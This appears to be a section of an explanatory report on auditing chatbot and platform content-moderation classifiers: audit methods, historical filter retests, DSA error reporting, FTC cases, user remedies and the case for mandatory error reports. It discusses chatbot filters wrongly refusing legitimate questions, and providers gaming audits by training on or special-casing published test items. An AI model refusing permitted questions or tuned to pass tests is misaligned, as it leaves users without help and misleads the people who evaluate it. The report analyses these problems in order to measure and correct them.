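A judge may also make the same mistakes as the control it checks, especially if the same company trained both. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when a filter, its reviewers and its auditors misread a policy in the same way, the audit overstates the filter's quality and its figures don't show the error. And a judge that works from the provider's policy can't determine what a parent wanted. It would need the parent's own labels or instructions, and someone would have to check the judge's decisions against them.

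### Privacy and tests that leak

A larger sample makes an audit more precise but exposes more conversations. Pinterest gives its labelling model the content without the users' identities and limits how long it keeps the data. Chatbot conversations are harder to anonymise, because a conversation about an illness or a family argument can identify someone even without a name.

With stratified sampling, auditors can get the same precision from fewer conversations. They can also work on the provider's computers and take away only the totals. They could ask for volunteers, but people who ask about abortion or self-harm may be less willing to share their messages, and the audit would then miss some of the users most at risk of a wrong block.

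Published test items protect privacy better, but if a provider trains on them, the control may do well on the test without improving for users. Auditors can keep some items secret, replace them regularly, and compare scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. A control that does much better on the old items was probably trained on them. Sending secret items to a provider's service reveals them to the provider, so auditors can't reuse them indefinitely.

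### How published audits compare

Outsiders can study a platform's chat moderation without access to its logs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games on the gaming platform and used text recognition to extract about two million messages. They removed names and personal details and grouped the messages into 50-line conversations. A language model run on their own computers flagged 7,254 of the 38,856 conversations as potentially unsafe.

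The 19% is not a miss rate, because the researchers reviewed flagged conversations only until they stopped finding new kinds of problem and didn't systematically check the ones the model had passed. They also saw the chat only after moderation, with blocked words replaced by symbols, so they couldn't judge whether those blocks were right. Their study is good evidence that grooming and harassment get through moderation, but it doesn't measure how often.

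| Audit | Items | What it can measure | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobi and colleagues | Content that users viewed | Violations that users saw | Platform's policy |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Recorded public chat | Kinds of miss | Platform's policy |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Public datasets and paired sentences | Both kinds of error on test items | Dataset labels |
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed Wikipedia pages | Changes in refusals over time | None |
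| Agarwal and colleagues (proposal) | Appeals and user reports | Minimum number of errors | Platform's policy |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 comments per person | Both kinds of error on test items | Setter's labels |

Pinterest's method comes closest to the sampling procedure in the worked example, but it covers only content that people saw, so it doesn't measure how often content is wrongly blocked. Wang and colleagues used the right standard for fidelity, but toxic comments made up a far larger share of their dataset than they would of real traffic.

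None of these audits combines labels from the people who set the control with a sample of real decisions. A provider could do this on a modest scale. Two hundred consenting adults who each labelled 12 of their own items would supply the 2,400 labels in the example. If one or two of each person's items came from what the control blocked and the rest from what it allowed, the provider could estimate the share of blocks that were wrong to within a few percentage points, though its estimate of recall would still be rough.

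## Who can inspect these classifiers, and what happens when an error is found?

In early 2002, Edelman checked which of the 6,777 blocked pages he had listed for the library case the filters still blocked. He had submitted the list on October 15, 2001, and people were discussing it publicly by October 30 (Slashdot, *Thousands of Sites Wrongly Blocked*), so the filter companies had more than three months to respond. *Supplemental Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* (Edelman, 2002) gives results for three of the four filters, because his subscription to SmartFilter had run out.

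| Filter | Listed pages blocked in 2001 | Still blocked at the retest | Share still blocked | Newly blocked at the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Patrol | 1,942 | 139 | 7.16% | 637 |
| N2H2 | 4,895 | 2,697 | 55.10% | 471 |
| Websense | 2,150 | 1,640 | 76.28% | 61 |

All three companies could have read the same list, but only Cyber Patrol's maker unblocked nearly all of its pages. Publishing errors can therefore work as a remedy if the company chooses to act on them. Edelman did not keep any errors private for comparison, so some of the unblocking may have come from routine updates.

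The last column shows that Cyber Patrol improved less than the 93% drop suggests. By March 2002 the filter had started blocking 637 pages that were on Edelman's list only because another filter had blocked them. Counting these, it blocked 776 of the listed pages, 60% fewer than before.

Cyber Patrol's maker may not have rechecked the pages one by one either. Cyber Patrol still blocked 6% of the pages that Janes's reviewers had judged suitable for a library, almost the same as the 7% it blocked across the whole list. If the company had reviewed each page, it should have unblocked the suitable ones more often than the rest. Unblocking the listed addresses in bulk would produce the pattern Edelman found and leave the methods that caused the errors unchanged.

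A chatbot provider could do the same today by making exceptions for the exact prompts in a published test, which is one more reason for auditors to keep replacing their test items.

### The right to decrypt a blocklist

Filter companies kept their lists secret partly because the lists were expensive to compile and competitors could copy them. They also worried that people would use a list of pornographic sites to find pornography. Edelman explains in *Sites Blocked by Internet Filtering Programs* that a court order kept parts of his work confidential even in the library case.

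For six years, US copyright law let researchers get around this secrecy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including encrypted blocklists. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for lawful uses that the ban would obstruct. One of the first two exemptions, in October 2000, let people decrypt the lists of websites that filters blocked.

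The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2003 over the objections of filter companies, which argued that it would undermine their software and that the public already had reasonable ways to find out what a filter blocked. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2003) concludes that the information available was too limited for "comprehensive or meaningful analysis", and that critics should be able to see the complete lists. The office accepted one of the companies' concerns, so the exemption excluded the lists used by antivirus, firewall and anti-spam programs.

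Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who supported the exemption, answered the argument about misuse in *Censorware DMCA Exemption Reply Comment*. He said filter companies advertised their products by handing out lists of sex sites that their competitors had failed to block, so they could hardly complain that researchers who examined blocklists would harm the public.

The exemption ended in November 2006. Supporters had to prove their case again every three years, but this time they relied on the evidence from 2003 and argued that nothing had changed. The office's next notice, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006), notes that they offered no new facts and no evidence that anyone had used the exemption since 2003.

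A similar exemption would be of little use for today's chatbots. A decrypted blocklist shows every site a filter blocks, but a trained classifier contains no such list, and a chatbot's classifier usually runs on the provider's own computers. Outsiders can test the classifier with sample questions, as Edelman tested filters with web addresses. The public-records requests that The Markup sent to school districts don't work on private companies. To learn how often a classifier errs on real conversations, outsiders need the provider to publish the figures or share the data.

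### What platforms must report in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services, except for small companies, to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Each report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated moderation. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, and these services must break the figures down by language.

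The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template for the reports. Companies have to give the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on what the system failed to remove. The instructions don't specify how to find those misses, how to choose a sample, who should label it or how to report the margin of error.

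Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that used the template, which cover July to December 2025. The three figures in each report can be used to work out what share of the tested items broke the platform's rules. Misses and wrong removals together make up all the errors, so

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

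The last column of the table shows the result.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Less than 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
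| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |

Facebook's figures could describe ordinary posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's figures could describe ordinary posts only if almost everything on TikTok broke its rules, so TikTok more likely tested its classifiers on items that something had already flagged. Such a sample leaves out most of what the classifiers missed. TikTok's 94% recall and Facebook's 52% are therefore not evidence that TikTok catches a larger share of violations. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, but they might be averages over several classifiers or countries.

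YouTube's figures for users' content also show high accuracy alongside many misses, but they probably don't measure what they appear to. Taken literally, they mean that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules and that the classifiers caught 16 of them, a recall of 0.15%. But YouTube also reported almost 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in those six months. If even a tenth of those came from classifiers with recall that low, YouTube would have missed more than a billion violations, which seems unlikely.

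These figures don't include a false positive rate, which the template doesn't require, so users can't learn from them how likely a platform is to remove an acceptable post. The figures also appear to be based on each platform's own rules, so they wouldn't show any mismatch between those rules and what users want.

Compliance was uneven too. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

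The DSA also has a public database to which platforms must send their reasons for each decision to restrict content. Outsiders could in principle use it to check the platforms' reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found that the two often disagree. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its rules on users' content, while the database has about 170,000. X reported 20.87 million such actions and sent none of them to the database. Even complete records would not let outsiders identify wrong removals, because the database doesn't include the posts.

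### Audits and access to data

Very large services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, which doesn't necessarily show whether a control does what its users intended. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company filled in the template correctly without learning how many acceptable posts its classifiers removed. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared published audits and found that results were improving but content moderation and transparency reporting remained weak points.

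Researchers could learn more if they had access to a service's data. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers vetted by officials can request unpublished data from a very large service for projects on "systemic risks" such as harm to minors, public health or fundamental rights. Other researchers can use the service's publicly accessible data, but chatbot conversations are private, so this would show very little about wrong refusals. A vetted researcher might be able to request the samples of blocked and allowed messages that a proper audit needs, but the request would have to fit the law's definition of a systemic risk and protect users' privacy.

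### Which of these duties apply to chatbots?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold for designation.

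It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) concludes that the duties apply to search, but that it is unsettled whether they also apply to ordinary chat. Chat might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from its training alone. Rules that covered only search would be awkward to apply, because ChatGPT can start a search without being asked, so one answer in a conversation could fall under the strict rules and the next one outside them.

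OpenAI already publishes the basic report that the DSA requires of smaller services. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but the section contains no error rate. Instead, it reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on a measure that combines precision and recall, in an internal test. It doesn't give the old model's score, so the rise could be from 0.3 to 0.43 or from 0.6 to 0.85.

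The section covers accounts and custom versions of ChatGPT that users share with each other. This fits the law, which defines content moderation as dealing with content that a service's users provide. The settings described in the earlier sections mostly control what the chatbot produces, so the report probably doesn't need to include errors such as a filter withholding ChatGPT's answer about contraception or a parental alert never arriving. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT's ordinary chat among the services covered, but that doesn't change the definition. From January, such errors may matter more for OpenAI's risk assessment, which has to consider minors and mental well-being.

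### When a company claims that a control works

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to explain in their terms what automated detection they use, and to accept complaints from users who think it was used in ways the terms don't allow. OpenAI invites such complaints on its page for UK users. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covered chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other. Ofcom also requires some services to use "highly effective" age checks, which must be accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but it has not set a maximum error rate.

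The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's error reports, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so over claims about classifiers.

In 2024, the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to minors. The FTC had alleged, among other things, that they falsely claimed to use AI to filter out bullying. Later that year the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well its scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. One school's scanner had missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

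A 2025 FTC case concerned Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is close to guessing if half the texts were written by AI. The detector had been trained mainly on academic writing. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims that it could not support with evidence.

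This kind of enforcement works best against precise claims. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "may respond more cautiously" when the sensitive-content switch is on would be very hard to prove false. A company that fears the FTC can measure and publish its error rate, or it can describe the control more vaguely, which is cheaper. Deception cases also come after the fact, and they help users only if someone has tested the product.

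### What can the affected user do?

Someone who runs into a wrong block usually has one of four remedies, and some have none.

| Remedy | Delay | What the user gives up | Who is left out or put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the control off | None | Nothing, but correct blocks go too | Anyone whose control someone else has set |
| Asking to unblock an item | Minutes to days | The subject of interest, and often a name | People with embarrassing or risky questions |
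| Appealing a decision | Varies | Anonymity, and time | People who don't know about the decision, or fear a penalty |
| Proving one's age | The time it takes to pass the check | A selfie or an ID | Minors, and adults who lack ID or don't trust the check |

Turning the control off is the best remedy for adults who set it themselves. The government promised library patrons the same remedy in 2003, but the *Bradburn* case showed that a library could legally refuse it. This remedy doesn't help a teenager whose parent controls the setting.

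Few people ask anyone to unblock a site, as Westerville's library records showed. In Britain, Blocked.org.uk makes it easier by letting people send these requests to internet providers. People had made 1,881 requests through it since 2017, according to Top10VPN and ORG's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* (2019). The same project had indexed more than 35 million websites. A website's owner or a volunteer can make the request, so a reader doesn't have to reveal an interest in the site's subject.

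Appeals are far more common on social media. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. That is about 50 million decisions. Review often changes the result, then, though 30% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. Users can next turn to independent dispute bodies. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies sided against the platform in 52% of the disputes they resolved. They had reviewed only about 1,800 cases involving major platforms in the period it describes.

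Appealing to OpenAI is less straightforward. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company "may" notify users of a decision against them, and that they can appeal by email or through customer support. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to action against the user, which could deter someone with a borderline case from appealing.

Reports of harmful content can go unanswered too. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT responses through OpenAI's EU form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, with 20 reports from one account, but they concerned self-harm, suicide and eating disorders.

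For an ordinary refusal in a chat, there may be nothing to appeal. The user can only rephrase the question, which is quick and private and often works. But OpenAI also runs an automated system that counts an account's policy violations and sends warnings. If the classifier wrongly treats a question as a violation, a user who tries five versions of it could receive warnings for repeated violations.

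ChatGPT lets adults it has mistaken for teenagers prove their age. Unlike the other remedies, this replaces the classifier's guess with better evidence, and the correction lasts. The burden falls entirely on the misclassified adults.

### Should providers have to report their errors?

One of several reasonable objections providers have to compulsory error reports is that the figures would mislead people. A company that searches hard for its own misses will report a lower recall than one that checks only what it has already flagged, and readers will conclude that the careful company has the worse filter. Facebook's 52% next to TikTok's 94% is an example. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that better instructions would not fully solve this problem, because any measure of accuracy involves a value judgment about which errors matter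 most.

That is a good argument against the present template but a weak one against reporting. Regulators could require companies to report the number of correct blocks, wrong blocks, misses and correct passes, along with how they chose the sample and who labelled it. Readers, rather than the company, could then decide which errors matter more, and calculate recall if they care more about misses or the false positive rate if they care more about wrong blocks.

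Providers can also argue that publishing details helps people evade their filters. That is true of thresholds and of examples that slipped through, especially for fraud or malicious software, where attackers adapt quickly. An overall error rate helps an attacker very little, because knowing that a filter misses 10% of sexual role-play doesn't reveal which 10%.

Cost and privacy are more serious objections. Estimating rare misses precisely takes tens of thousands of labeled conversations, and someone has to read them. Even a breakdown by language can require new monitoring. Snapchat said it reported by country because it doesn't generally track the language of its users' content. Regulators can limit the burden by exempting small companies, as the DSA does, and by accepting small samples from consenting users, as long as companies state the margins of error.

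Finally, voluntary reporting puts companies that publish their error rates at a disadvantage, because plaintiffs can use those figures against them but have no such figures for a competitor that never measures its errors. Legally requiring all large providers to report would remove that disadvantage, particularly if the law also stopped plaintiffs from treating an honestly reported error rate as proof of negligence.
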